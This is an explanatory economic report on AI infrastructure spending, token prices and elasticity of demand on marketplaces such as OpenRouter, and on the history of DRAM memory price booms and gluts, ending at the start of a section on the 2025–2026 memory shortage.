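Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, invested $436 billion in 2025, according to McKinsey Global Institute. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to about $196 billion spent on AI chips that year by all buyers worldwide. Even if the hyperscalers had bought every one of those chips, more than half of their capital expenditure would have gone to other things, such as other server parts, networks, buildings and power equipment.

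Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle have kept increasing their spending in 2026, although part of the increase pays for more expensive components. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported that their combined capital expenditure was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Operating cash flow is the money a company's business brings in before it pays for investment. Companies that invest more than this have to borrow, sell shares or draw on their savings.

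When a company buys chips with borrowed money, its spending reflects the demand it expects over the life of the chips, not only what customers are paying today. Expected demand can disappear quickly, as it did in 2001, and spending on computers could then drop even as they became cheaper.

### Growth in computing capacity

Epoch AI estimated in late 2026 that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its Rubin chips by the end of July.

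These estimates cover new capacity, not the total in use. When sales grow this fast, recent chips make up much of the total. In the data behind Epoch AI's price series, buyers acquired about 25% of all the performance sold between 2023 and 2025 in the final quarter of that period. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported in January that the combined computing capacity of the world's AI chips had passed that of 15 million H100s.

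### Electricity in data centres

Greater efficiency does not always bring a large rise in the use of a resource, as data centres showed in the 2010s. Masanet and colleagues estimated in 2020 that data centres' electricity use rose by 6% between 2010 and 2018, or only 0.7% a year, whereas Jevons described a tenfold rise in coal use in Scottish ironmaking.

*The environmental impact of ICT* (Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre, 2026) reports International Energy Agency (IEA) figures showing that growth in electricity use sped up around 2017 to about 12% a year, a rate that more than doubles consumption in seven years. Consumption reached about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. The IEA's central scenario has it rising to around 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, which would require growth of about 16% a year. The IEA's period of faster growth overlaps slightly with the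 flat period in Masanet and colleagues' estimates, so the two sources differ slightly on when growth sped up.

This growth began about five years before ChatGPT, so AI chips cannot explain its start. Rottenberg and colleagues attribute the acceleration to cloud computing, online media and social networks as well as AI. The IEA has collected estimates of AI's share of the electricity, and they vary widely, partly because data centres often run AI and other work on the same equipment.

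In January 2026, The Decoder put the power needs of the world's AI chips at over 10 gigawatts. A constant draw of 10 gigawatts adds up to about 88 terawatt-hours a year, a fifth of what all data centres used in 2024. By July, Epoch AI put AI computing's power draw at tens of gigawatts, comparable to that of New York state.

Chips have kept getting more efficient, but a dollar's worth of AI chips still needs roughly as much power as before. When spending on chips rises 16-fold, the power needed for the new chips also rises roughly 16-fold, even though each calculation takes about 60% less electricity. In the 2010s, businesses mostly used the efficiency gains to do more computing with about the same electricity. Since 2023, AI companies' chip purchases have grown much faster than chip efficiency.

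## AI model prices and how buyers respond to them

Most businesses that use AI models pay for tokens rather than buying or renting chips. The price of a token depends on software and the seller's margin as well as hardware. In 2026 the average price customers paid per token on one large marketplace fell steeply, even though chip rents were rising.

### From chip rents to token prices

Suppose a provider rents a chip for r dollars an hour. The chip produces n tokens a second when it is busy, customers keep it busy for a share u of the time, and chip rent takes up a share c of the provider's revenue. The price per token is then

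price = r / (3,600 × n × u × c).

The chip in the earlier example costs 65 cents per million tokens if it is never idle. If it is busy half the time and the provider spends half its revenue on chip rent, the price is $2.61. Software that doubles the chip's output cuts the price to $1.31 if the provider passes on the whole saving. A provider that kept charging $2.61 would spend a quarter of its revenue on chips and have more left for research, staff and profit.

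Providers also charge different rates for different types of token. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual order, from cheapest to most expensive. Cached tokens are the cheapest because the provider has stored the results of reading the same text before. Prompt tokens, the text a customer sends, are fairly cheap because the model reads them in a single pass. Completion tokens, the text the model writes, cost more because the model produces them one at a time. The median ratio of completion price to prompt price is three. Reasoning tokens, which the model writes while working towards an answer, cost the most.

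Caching can greatly reduce the average price per token even when list prices stay the same. Suppose a model costs $1 per million prompt tokens, $3 per million completion tokens and 10 cents per million cached tokens. An AI agent sends it 50,000 tokens, of which 45,000 repeat earlier text, and gets 1,000 back. The call costs 5.3 cents without caching and 1.25 cents with it, a fall of 76%. Agents resend much of the same text at every step, so as their share of use grows, token counts rise and the average price falls.

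#### Open and closed models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with enough chips can run these open models and sell the tokens they generate. Closed models are available only from their developers and from companies that have a contract with those developers.

Demirer and colleagues collected prices from OpenRouter, an online marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of models from many providers. Open models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark score. A company that hosts an open model pays for chips but not for the model's development, and it may compete with more than 20 others selling the same model.

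The price gap between closed and open models doesn't measure the profit on closed models, because their developers also have to recover the cost of research and training, and the models may be larger or better in ways that benchmarks miss. Customers seem to value something the scores leave out, since closed models still handled about three-quarters of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025.

Providers rarely change the price of a closed model after launch. In a typical week of 2025, they changed prices for about 10% of the open-model tokens customers used, but only 1% of the closed-model tokens. The difference persisted in 2026. *OpenRouter price changes* (overfeed.news, 2026) recorded list prices daily from late August to mid-November and found at least one change for almost half of the open models and 6% of the closed ones. New closed models often cost the same as the ones they replace, as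 Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet did. As with Intel's processors, buyers get much of the improvement as a better product at the old price.

### The price of fixed quality and the price people paid

Demirer and colleagues grouped models by their score on an index of eight benchmarks and tracked the lowest price in each group. For models as good as OpenAI's GPT-4, that price fell by a factor of 1,000 in two years, or a factor of about 32 each year. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis give the same two-year figure in the 2026 *Journal of Economic Perspectives* version.

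Gundlach and colleagues found a much slower fall, by a factor of five to ten a year, or 25 to 100 over two years. Part of the difference may come from how many tokens a model needs. The thousandfold figure measures the fall in the price of a prompt token, so if the cheapest model that matches GPT-4 uses ten times as many tokens to reach an answer, the answer has become only about 100 times cheaper. Tracking the cheapest model in each group also gives a faster fall than most customers experience, because few switch every time a cheaper model appears.

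During 2025, OpenRouter's customers mostly moved to better models rather than paying lower prices. The average price they paid hardly changed, at about $1 per million prompt tokens and between $2 and $4 per million completion tokens, before any discount for caching. The median score of the models they used, weighted by tokens, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on an index where the best model scored just over 0.7.

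The quality buyers paid for depended on the work. In late 2025, programmers used the most capable models, which scored 0.51 on average, while people translating text used models that scored 0.32 and paid 17 cents per million prompt tokens. Few buyers paid for the very best models, even among heavy users of good ones, and nine-tenths of all tokens came from models scoring about 0.6 or less.

The price of fixed quality and the average price per token give very different elasticities unless each is paired with a matching measure of quantity. Suppose the price of fixed quality falls 32-fold in a year while the average price per token stays the same and customers use ten times as many tokens. Spending rises tenfold. Dividing the growth in tokens by the fall in the price of fixed quality, both in logarithms, gives an apparent elasticity of about 0.7, which would mean that spending had fallen. This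 calculation wrongly treats a token from this year's model as equal to one from last year's. Adjusted for quality, customers bought 320 times as much, and the apparent elasticity is about 1.7.

#### Prices in 2026

The prices of the most capable models rose in 2026. The venture capitalist Tunguz writes in *There's not enough AI* that Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of its Opus 5. The output price of Google's leading Gemini model had risen from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. But five days after Anthropic's launch, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%.

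Fable 5 was a new model, so its higher price doesn't contradict the fall in the price of a fixed level of quality. The higher price shows that developers expected some customers to pay much more for better results.

Selland (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, found that about 80% of OpenRouter's token volume in August and early September went to models priced below $1 per million input tokens, and only 3.3% to models priced at $5 or more. The two groups' shares of spending must have been far closer. If the cheaper models averaged 20 cents per million tokens, the 3.3% of tokens at $5 would have cost customers about as much as the 80% that went to the cheaper models.

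The average price also fell in 2026, unlike in 2025. On OpenRouter, it dropped by 83% between the weeks of 5 January and 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026).

### Estimating the elasticity from competing providers

Researchers can learn little about how buyers respond to price by comparing prices and use across models, because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. Demirer and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing providers that sell the same open model at different prices. They could not do this with closed models, because each one cost nearly the same from every provider.

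Their data contain 32,539 observations, each giving the tokens that one provider sold of one model on one day. The regression has the form

ln(tokens) = b × ln(price) + effects of speed, delay and maximum prompt length + fixed effects.

The coefficient b is the elasticity with a minus sign. Fixed effects are separate constants for each date, model or provider, which remove differences between them that stay the same. The table shows how b changed as the researchers added more fixed effects, with 95% ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

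| Fixed effects | Price coefficient | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Date | −0.55 | −0.73 to −0.37 |
| Date and model | −1.08 | −1.45 to −0.71 |
| Each model on each date, and each provider of each model | −1.11 | −1.54 to −0.68 |

The regression with fixed effects only for the date still compares models of different quality. An expensive model may sell well because it is good, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. The coefficient doubles when the regression compares providers of the same model. Demirer and colleagues prefer the estimate in the last row, which also controls for lasting differences between providers, such as reliability.

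An elasticity of 1.11 would mean that a price cut slightly raises spending. But the range runs from well below one to well above it, and the figure covers only one provider's sales.

#### Switching between providers

Suppose A and B each sell half of a model's tokens, and A cuts its price by 1%. The regression gives a coefficient of −1.11 if A's sales then rise by 1.11% compared with B's. That can happen in two very different ways:

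- A gains 1.11% from new uses and B loses nothing. If both providers cut their prices, total use would rise by 1.11%.
- A gains 0.555% and B loses 0.555%, because customers switch. If both cut their prices, nobody would have a reason to switch, and total use would not rise at all.

The elasticity for the model as a whole could therefore be anywhere from zero to 1.11. Some of the model's new use may also come from customers switching from other models, so the elasticity for all AI models together is probably even lower. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the market's short-run elasticity is substantially below the provider-level figure, which makes a short-run Jevons effect unlikely.

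Their estimate has other weaknesses, and they call it preliminary. Customers on OpenRouter can choose a provider or let the marketplace's software choose, and the software favours cheap providers. Part of the response to price may therefore come from the software and not from buyers. Providers also adjust their prices to demand. A provider with idle chips may cut its price because it has few customers, which would make the response to lower prices look weaker than it is.

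#### Why the long run may differ

A company may take months to decide whether to use AI for a task and then build the software. A price cut will not affect that decision within a month, but several years of falling prices might. Demirer and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about the long-run elasticity, and point out that their low short-run estimate is compatible with the enormous growth in token use.

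Companies' use of models on Microsoft's Azure cloud service is consistent with slow adjustment. In mid-2025, more than half of the companies used only one model in a given month, and most of the rest sent more than 90% of their tokens to one model.

Model launches give some evidence about which price cuts bring new use. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on OpenRouter fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. In the same month, Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model that was not among the most capable. Its growth took little use from other popular models and seemed to add to total use. But OpenRouter was growing quickly anyway, and total use did not jump unusually after most launches.

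Temporary price cuts can also raise use after they end. In August 2026, OpenRouter reported that many customers had kept using Luna and Terra, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, after temporary discounts on them ended. Average daily use was higher than during the discounts, mostly because of a few very large customers.

An estimate based on daily prices would miss much of such a delayed response. But some of these customers may have switched from other models, and a few large buyers are weak evidence about the whole market.

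### A much lower estimate, and older ones for cloud servers

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter's staff and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found much less response to price. It compared the cost and total use of the models on OpenRouter's marketplace. A model that cost 10% less than another was used only 0.5% to 0.7% more on average, an elasticity of about 0.05 to 0.07.

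This figure has the same problem as the −0.55 in the table, but worse, because it compares all models without adjusting for quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 38 times as much per token as Qwen 2 7B, a small open model, and was used about 9,000 times as much, but this does not mean that raising Qwen's price would increase its use. Aubakirova and colleagues do not try to show cause and effect. They describe demand as inelastic overall but also see some evidence of the Jevons paradox among cheap, capable models such as Gemini 2.0 Flash, which developers built into many products.

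Economists have studied demand for cloud servers for longer. Hull and Sattath collected three estimates:

- Jiang, Lee and Zomaya, in *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market* (2016), put the elasticity of demand for Amazon's cloud servers in 2013 at 1.2.
- Jin, Peng and Wang, in *Firm Inertia in the Public Cloud* (2026), found average elasticities from 0.63 to 0.94 for different groups of virtual machines, which are portions of a server that work like separate computers. Only one category of large customers was slightly above one.
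- Brand, Castillo, Lohani and Musolff, in *Reliability and Pricing in Cloud Computing* (2025), found about 0.5 in a market where customers could choose between regular machines and cheaper ones that the provider may take back.

If the price halved, spending would rise by 15% at an elasticity of 1.2, fall by 4% to 23% at the elasticities Jin and colleagues found, and fall by 29% at an elasticity of 0.5.

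The 2013 estimate dates from a time when many companies had not yet moved any work to the cloud, so a lower price could still bring in new customers. That may explain why the estimate is higher, although differences in method could too. The estimates from Jin and colleagues measure how demand for one group of machines responds to that group's own price. Like the estimate for AI providers, they include customers who switch from similar products, so the elasticity for all cloud servers may be even lower.

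None of this work covers the main reason to expect elastic demand for AI, which is that cheaper models could take over tasks people do now. A customer in 2013 who rented twice as many servers was probably running more of the same kind of software. The cloud estimates are useful mainly because they show that a computing market can grow strongly with an elasticity below one.

### Tokens and spending in 2026

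According to Aubakirova and Midha (2025), OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, grew from about 10 trillion tokens a year to more than 100 trillion by mid-2025, and was processing over a trillion a day by late November 2025. By comparison, OpenAI's own service for software developers averaged about 8.6 trillion a day. By early December 2026, one model on OpenRouter, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, was processing about 78 trillion tokens a week, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, roughly 11 times the volume of the entire marketplace a year earlier.

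Between January and November 2026, paid use on OpenRouter rose 44-fold, while spending rose only 7.6-fold. The computing needed to produce the tokens probably also rose less than 44-fold, because many of the new tokens came from small, efficient models. Tencent says its Hy4 Flash model uses only 12 billion of its 224 billion parameters, or learned numbers, at a time. Producing a token with 12 billion parameters takes about a tenth as much arithmetic as with 120 billion.

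#### One month as an example

Paid token use rose by 79% from October to November 2026 while the average price fell by 39% and spending rose by 8%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). The apparent elasticity is

ln 1.79 / ln(1 / 0.61) = 0.58 / 0.49 ≈ 1.2.

If this were the true elasticity, every halving of token prices would raise spending by about 15%. But the same figures could arise without any seller cutting a price. Suppose customers used 100 million tokens in October at $1 per million, and in November used the same 100 million at the same price plus 79 million from a new model at 10 cents per million. Token use would rise by 79% and spending by 8%, while the average price would fall by 40%.

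A shift to cheaper models probably explains the lower average price buyers paid in November 2026. EconoTimes reports higher use of two cheap models, Hy4 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017. *OpenRouter in November 2026* (overfeed.news, 2026) found that 83% of the paid models on OpenRouter kept the same list price all month, and that there were almost as many price rises as cuts. EconoTimes doesn't name the publisher of its November figures, so they may not cover the same market as OpenRouter's. Chip rents rose that month, so cheaper hardware is an unlikely cause of the lower average price.

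A new cheap model cuts the price for customers whose work it can do but changes nothing for others, and the average price doesn't distinguish between the two groups. Demand also grew for reasons other than price, such as new customers and wider use of agents, so it appears more elastic than it is. A single month is also a very short period to judge from, since spending grew by 40% in October and about 8% in November.

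#### Has demand become less elastic?

OpenRouter's published measure of elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to 16 November. The investor Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, took this as a sign that the Jevons effect was weakening. He described the elasticity as falling ever closer to zero, although flat spending corresponds to an elasticity of one.

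The fall from 5.5 to 1.2 doesn't necessarily mean that buyers became less responsive either. If demand at any given price grows by a factor G while the price falls from p₀ to p₁, then

apparent elasticity = true elasticity + ln G / ln(p₀ / p₁).

Suppose the true elasticity is 0.8 in every quarter and demand at a given price always grows by 40%. The apparent elasticity is then 5.4 if the price falls by 7% but 1.2 if it falls by 57%, even though buyers respond to price in the same way. EconoTimes notes that use and spending moved more closely together earlier in the year, so the average price was falling more slowly then. The faster price decline later could account for much of the drop in OpenRouter's measure.

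Companies outside OpenRouter show a similar gap between use and spending. *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* (Tunguz, 2026) cites data on customers of Ramp, a corporate card provider. Their token use grew 11.1-fold and their spending 4.7-fold. The table compares this with the other figures for 2026.

| Buyers | Tokens | Spending | Average price | Apparent elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
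| OpenRouter, early January to mid-November | × 44 | × 7.6 | −83% | 2.2 |
| OpenRouter, latest four weeks against the previous four | × 1.39 | × 1.00 | −28% | 1.0 |
| Paid models, October to November (EconoTimes) | × 1.79 | × 1.08 | −39% | 1.2 |
| Ramp customers (Tunguz) | × 11.1 | × 4.7 | −58% | 2.8 |

Tunguz gives the fall in price for Ramp's customers as 43%, but growth of 11.1-fold in tokens and 4.7-fold in spending implies 58%. With his figure the apparent elasticity would be 4.3, so little should be read into any of these estimates. They all combine the response to price with other growth in demand, so they are more likely to overstate than understate how strongly buyers respond to price.

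OpenRouter's figures also leave out many of the largest purchases, because they exclude subscriptions, tokens that customers buy directly from a developer, and use that customers pay for through their own accounts with developers. A startup that grows large enough to sign a contract with Anthropic or OpenAI disappears from the data, even if its spending has multiplied. Flat spending on OpenRouter in the autumn of 2026 is therefore weak evidence that total spending on AI models had stopped growing.

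### Company budgets

Spending on language models doubled between late 2025 and June 2026, according to an index from the data firm Silicon Data reported by Fortune (2026). Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, called this "Jevons paradox in action", because the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023. The two figures cover different periods, so they can't be used to calculate an elasticity, but they show that lower prices had not reduced total spending.

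A company's budget can limit how far its spending rises. If a team always spends its whole budget, halving the price doubles its use and leaves its spending unchanged, so its price elasticity is exactly one.

A cap on each employee's spending limits it only for those who reach the cap. Suppose the cap is $1,600 a month, and an employee with a price elasticity of 1.5 spends $1,000. When the price halves, their spending rises to $1,414. A second halving would raise it to $2,000, but the cap stops it at $1,600, so spending rises by 13% instead of 41%. After that, further price cuts let the employee buy more tokens without spending more.

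Spending caps could help explain why token use on OpenRouter rose by 39% in four weeks while spending stayed flat, but there is no data on how many of its customers have them. A company may raise its cap the following year if it sees its programmers finish more work with cheaper tokens, or lower it if it sees little benefit. If most companies set budgets once a year, monthly figures will show an elasticity close to one whether companies later raise or lower their caps.

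## Why memory prices rise and fall

A gigabyte of DRAM, the standard working memory of computers and phones, has become roughly a trillion times cheaper since 1957. The price of a calculation fell by about as much, but the price of memory has fallen less smoothly. It jumped in 1987 and 1993, again from 2016, and has jumped once more since 2025. These jumps come from how companies make and sell memory, and can happen even while the technology improves.

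### How companies make and sell DRAM

A factory for DRAM memory chips costs billions of dollars and takes years to plan, build and equip. Makers therefore commit to new capacity long before they know what the chips will sell for.

Memory chips from different makers meet the same basic specifications, so they can usually replace one another in a computer. Irwin (1996), in *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, described the DRAM market as close to perfect competition because many firms sold a standard product. Most of those firms have since left the market. According to Flamm, Samsung, Hynix and Micron made 80% to 90% of world sales by 2011.

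Large computer makers buy memory directly from the manufacturers under contract. Smaller buyers go to distributors or to the spot market, where brokers sell chips for immediate delivery. *Measurement of DRAM Prices* (Flamm, 1993) cites an industry estimate that contracts covered about 70% of sales in early 1989, with distributors and the spot market at 15% each. Tezzaron's *DRAM pricing* puts the contract share at 75% to 80%.

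Contracts did not fix the price for long. Flamm studied several hundred contracts from 1985 to 1989, most of which ran for about three, six or twelve months. Buyers could usually negotiate the price down if the market fell, while manufacturers generally treated the agreed price as a ceiling. Buyers mainly benefited from an assured quantity. Purchasing managers told Flamm that in a severe shortage, getting enough chips could matter more than the price.

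### How a small shortage becomes a large price rise

Neither supply nor demand responds much to price within a few months. A factory that already runs day and night cannot make many more chips. In a slump, its owner has good reason to keep it running, because most of the cost went into building it.

Computer makers need memory for every machine, and it is usually a modest part of the cost, so the amount they buy responds little to its price. The earlier formula for an input's elasticity of demand was (1 − s)σ + sη. If memory is a tenth of a computer's cost (s = 0.1), nothing can replace it (σ = 0), and the elasticity of demand for computers is 2 (η = 2), then the elasticity of demand for memory is only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

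Suppose makers supply 5% less memory than buyers want at the current price. The price has to rise until buyers give up that 5%, and dividing 5% by 0.2 gives a rise of 25%. If the elasticity stays the same as the price changes, the exact formula is

new price / old price = (quantity supplied / quantity wanted at the old price)^(−1/ε) = 0.95^(−5) ≈ 1.29,

which is a rise of 29%. The table shows other cases at the same elasticity.

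| Supply compared with what buyers want at the old price | Change in price | Change in total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 10% short | +69% | +52% |
| 5% short | +29% | +23% |
| 5% surplus | −22% | −18% |
| 10% surplus | −38% | −32% |

A shortage like this can happen even while production is growing. If buyers want 20% more memory than last year and makers supply 14% more, the market is 5% short. With demand this inelastic, buyers spend more in total when there is too little memory and less when there is too much. Tezzaron observes that the number of bits sold grows every year while the market's dollar value moves erratically.

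The figure of 0.2 is an illustration. Demand becomes more elastic over time as computer makers redesign their products and programmers learn to use less memory.

Spot prices can move much further than contract prices. Suppose contract customers account for 75% of demand and receive everything they ordered. A 5% shortage then falls entirely on spot buyers, who get a fifth less than they want. At a demand elasticity of 0.2, the spot price triples.

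Something similar happened in 1987. Flamm collected prices from one of the largest American retailers of memory chips and found that the price of a 256-kilobit DRAM quadrupled between early 1987 and early 1988. American contract prices rose by 60%. Contract customers resold spare chips to brokers, which narrowed the gap.

### From shortage to glut

High prices encourage every maker to expand at once. Suppose the market is 5% short and each of three makers builds enough capacity to fill the gap alone. Supply rises from 95% to 110% of what buyers wanted at the original price, and the price falls to 38% below the original. The surplus may keep growing after the factories open, because engineers gradually learn to get more working chips from the same equipment.

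Weaker demand can make a glut much worse. American shipments of microcomputers grew fivefold between 1981 and 1984, then fell by 8% in 1985. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) reports that the DRAM market shrank by about 60% that year. A 64K chip that cost about $3.00 in early 1984 cost $0.75 by the middle of 1985. The newer 256K chip fell from $31 to $3, partly because new chips usually drop steeply in price. All the American companies that sold DRAM to others left the market except Texas Instruments and Micron.

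Prices fell even faster after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. Chip History's *The DRAM crash of 2008* puts the decline at 40% a quarter for the rest of that year. Contract prices stopped falling in January 2009, after makers had cut production, according to DigiTimes' *inSpectrum weekly memory market report*.

Whether a production cut pays depends on the maker's market share. If the elasticity of demand is 0.2, a maker with 5% of the market that cuts its output by a tenth raises the price by 2.5%, and its revenue falls by 8%. The same cut by a maker with a third of the market raises the price by 18% and the maker's revenue by 7%. In general, a small cut raises a maker's revenue if its market share is larger than the elasticity of demand, provided its rivals do not expand.

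Three large makers have more reason to hold back output than the many smaller makers of the 1980s did. During a glut in the 1990s, Tech Monitor reported production cuts by Samsung, Hyundai and LG, which together supplied 35% of the world market. Brokers soon found almost none of the three companies' chips on the spot market.

One type of memory can also be scarce while another is plentiful. Neowin's *Buyers enjoy fire sale in 256Mbit DRAMs* reports that the contract price of a 128-megabit chip tripled from $1.78 in November to $5.35 the following June. That June, the price of the 256-megabit version fell by 17% because supply had surged. Makers were probably switching to the larger chip faster than their customers were.

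### The price per gigabyte since 1957

The longest record of memory prices comes from John McCallum, a retired professor of computer science. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* adjusted his figures for inflation and found that the price fell by about 36% a year between 1957 and 2018, or tenfold every 5.1 years. From 2010 it fell by only 15% a year, a rate at which a tenfold fall would take 14 years.

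McCallum's data in that analysis end during a boom, which could exaggerate the slowdown. But a second series, from the research firm Objective Analysis, runs into 2019, when prices were falling again, and shows an even slower decline of 12% a year since 2010. Stanford's *Memory Prices* has since extended McCallum's record to 2026. It tracks the cheapest listed retail price, which can differ from what a large computer maker pays under contract.

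Flamm's later work on Moore's law tracks the prices of the chips themselves. Its figures up to 1999 come from average world selling prices, and the later ones come from the contract prices of South Korean exports. None of the figures are adjusted for inflation.

| Period | Change in DRAM price per year |
|---|---|
| 1974–1980 | −46% |
| 1980–1985 | −43% |
| 1985–1990 | −25% |
| 1990–1995 | −17% |
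| 1995–1999 | −46% |
| 2005–2011 | −38% |
| 2011–2016 | +2% |

Flamm links the slower declines between 1985 and 1995 to a series of trade disputes over memory chips. The standstill after 2011 had a more technical cause, which involved the pace of new manufacturing generations. Each generation roughly halves a component's area, so if the silicon costs no more to process, a new generation every two years lowers costs by 29% a year, one every three years by 21%, and one every five years by only 13%.

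Memory cells became particularly hard to shrink because each cell's capacitor has to hold enough charge for the chip to read reliably, however small the cell is. Makers kept the capacitor's capacity up by building it taller and narrower, which got harder with each generation. By 2016, Micron was regularly telling investors that "scaling limits" were slowing its growth.

Weaker competition may also have kept DRAM prices up, since only three large makers were left. But a few companies, including those three, also dominated flash memory, which keeps its data without power. Flash makers got around the difficulty of shrinking memory cells by stacking them in layers, and the price of South Korean flash exports fell by about 13% a year from 2011 to 2016. That contrast makes the technical explanation for DRAM prices more convincing.

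### The shortage of 1987 and 1988

After the glut of 1985, American chipmakers accused their Japanese rivals of dumping, or selling abroad at unfairly low prices. Under a trade agreement signed in September 1986, Japan promised to stop dumping, and the US Commerce Department set a minimum price for each Japanese company every quarter. Japan's trade ministry restricted exports to raise prices, and in February 1987 it recommended that companies cut production by 10%.

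Irwin reports that the price of a 256K chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. According to Flamm, these were the first substantial and sustained increases in memory prices in the recorded history of the chip industry.

People disagreed at the time about whether the agreement was to blame. Flamm thought it was reasonable to suspect that the agreement had triggered the reversal. Japanese companies made 80% to 90% of the world's DRAM, so a 10% cut in their output would have removed 8% to 9% of world supply. At an elasticity of 0.2, that would raise the price by 52% to 60%, which is close to the actual rise in contract prices. This is weak evidence that the agreement caused the rise, because companies did not fully follow the ministry's guidance and the elasticity is assumed, but it shows that the cuts were large enough to affect prices.

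Defenders of the agreement argued that ending it would not increase the supply of chips. In a 1988 defence published by Tech Monitor, they also pointed to shortages in 1980 and 1984, before the agreement existed. Ernie (2016), who writes the technology newsletter Tedium, mostly blames chipmakers that underestimated demand after the 1985 slump.

Irwin gives weight to both causes. Demand for computers was surging, and the production limits had by then discouraged investment in new capacity. The agreement's defenders may therefore have been right that ending it in 1988 would have brought no quick relief, because factories not yet under construction could not have produced chips that year.

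The agreement also set minimum prices for EPROMs, another kind of memory chip, but their price did not jump. Japanese companies had a much smaller share of that market, and several American makers had stayed in it. Price floors alone were evidently not enough to cause a shortage. The DRAM market was more vulnerable because most DRAM was made in one country, whose government was restraining output.

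Expensive memory raised the cost of computers. Reason's *When the Chips Are Down*, an opinion article against the agreement, cites Flamm's estimate that it added more than $100 to the price of a $600 personal computer. Computers still got cheaper, but more slowly for a time. The official US price index for computers fell by about 11% a year between 1984 and 1991, compared with 16% to 17% a year from 1970 to 1984 and about 18% a year from 1991 to 2000. Memory was probably only one reason for the slower decline.

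High prices during the shortage also sped up the entry of the South Korean companies Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai. By 1990, memory cost about four times as much as it would have if the decline of 1980 to 1985 had continued. The price floors ended in 1991, but DRAM prices did not return to their earlier rate of decline until the second half of the 1990s, and that did not close the gap.

### The resin explosion of 1993

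On 4 July 1993, an explosion shut down a Sumitomo Chemical plant in Niihama, Japan, that made about 60% of the world's supply of an epoxy resin used in chip packaging. Spot prices for memory soon rose by at least 30% and in some cases doubled. Tech Monitor reported that distributors were asking $65 to $72 for a one-megabyte module that had cost $33 a week earlier.

Buyers were paying for chips because they feared they would not be able to get them later, but no shortage had yet occurred. Other resin suppliers were running well below capacity, and according to Tech Monitor, most chipmakers still had one or two months of resin in stock in August.

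Such fears can raise prices sharply even if production doesn't fall. If every buyer tries to add two working days' worth of memory to its stocks within a month, orders rise by about a tenth. At an elasticity of 0.2, the price rises by 61%.

Large computer makers had big stocks of memory, so the price rise did not affect them immediately. Small companies that assembled a few dozen machines a day had to pay the new price, which added roughly $130 to $160 to the cost of a computer with four megabytes. Sumitomo had expected the restart to take at least six months, but the plant was running again by December. The Los Angeles Times' *Technology & Telecommunications* column reported that the industry no longer expected a shortage.

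Memory production itself can be just as concentrated. In September 2013, a fire hit an SK Hynix factory in Wuxi, China, that made almost a sixth of the world's DRAM (Wang, 2013, *China fire rattles world chip supply chain*). If the whole plant had stayed shut and makers had no stocks to sell, losing 15% of world supply would have more than doubled the price at an elasticity of 0.2.

### The boom of 2016 to 2018

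Memory prices rose again from the second half of 2016 and stayed high until late 2018. Data centres and phones needed more memory, while slower progress in shrinking cells made it harder for makers to increase the output of their existing factories. Samsung's recall of its Galaxy Note 7 phone in late 2016 is unlikely to explain prices that were still high two years later, though Battle Penguin's *When was the last time RAM was this expensive?* (2026), a hobbyist's account, suggests it may have limited supply.

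By the summer of 2019, the shortage had turned into a glut. The contract price of an eight-gigabyte memory module fell 10.5% in July, from $28.50 to $25.50. TrendForce's *Spot and Contract Prices Split Ways* (2019) reports that spot prices rose 24% that month as traders reacted to the news, but the spot market was too small to absorb the makers' unsold stocks. For a few weeks, spot prices moved in the opposite direction from most of the market.

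The official US price index for computers has hardly moved since 2010, so the boom cannot have raised the price of whole computers by much, though it may have kept that price from falling. For example, if memory makes up a tenth of a computer's cost and doubles in price while everything else gets 11% cheaper, the computer costs about the same as before.

Memory kept getting cheaper in the early 2020s. The Battle Penguin account lists a price of about $4.69 per gigabyte for one common type in August 2023, and purchase prices of $3.28 in July 2024 and $2.69 in September 2025. These are one person's figures for two different sizes of kit, but they imply that prices fell about 23% a year until just before the current shortage, faster than the average for the 2010s.

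## The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

Memory was still getting cheaper at the start of 2025. Computer makers were using up their stocks, and the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM (all DRAM except HBM) would fall by 8% to 13% in the first quarter, according to I-Connect007's *Passive Buyer Strategies Drive DRAM Contract Prices Down Across the Board*. Memory makers' DRAM revenue rose from $27 billion that quarter to almost $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly because prices rose.

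### From falling prices to records

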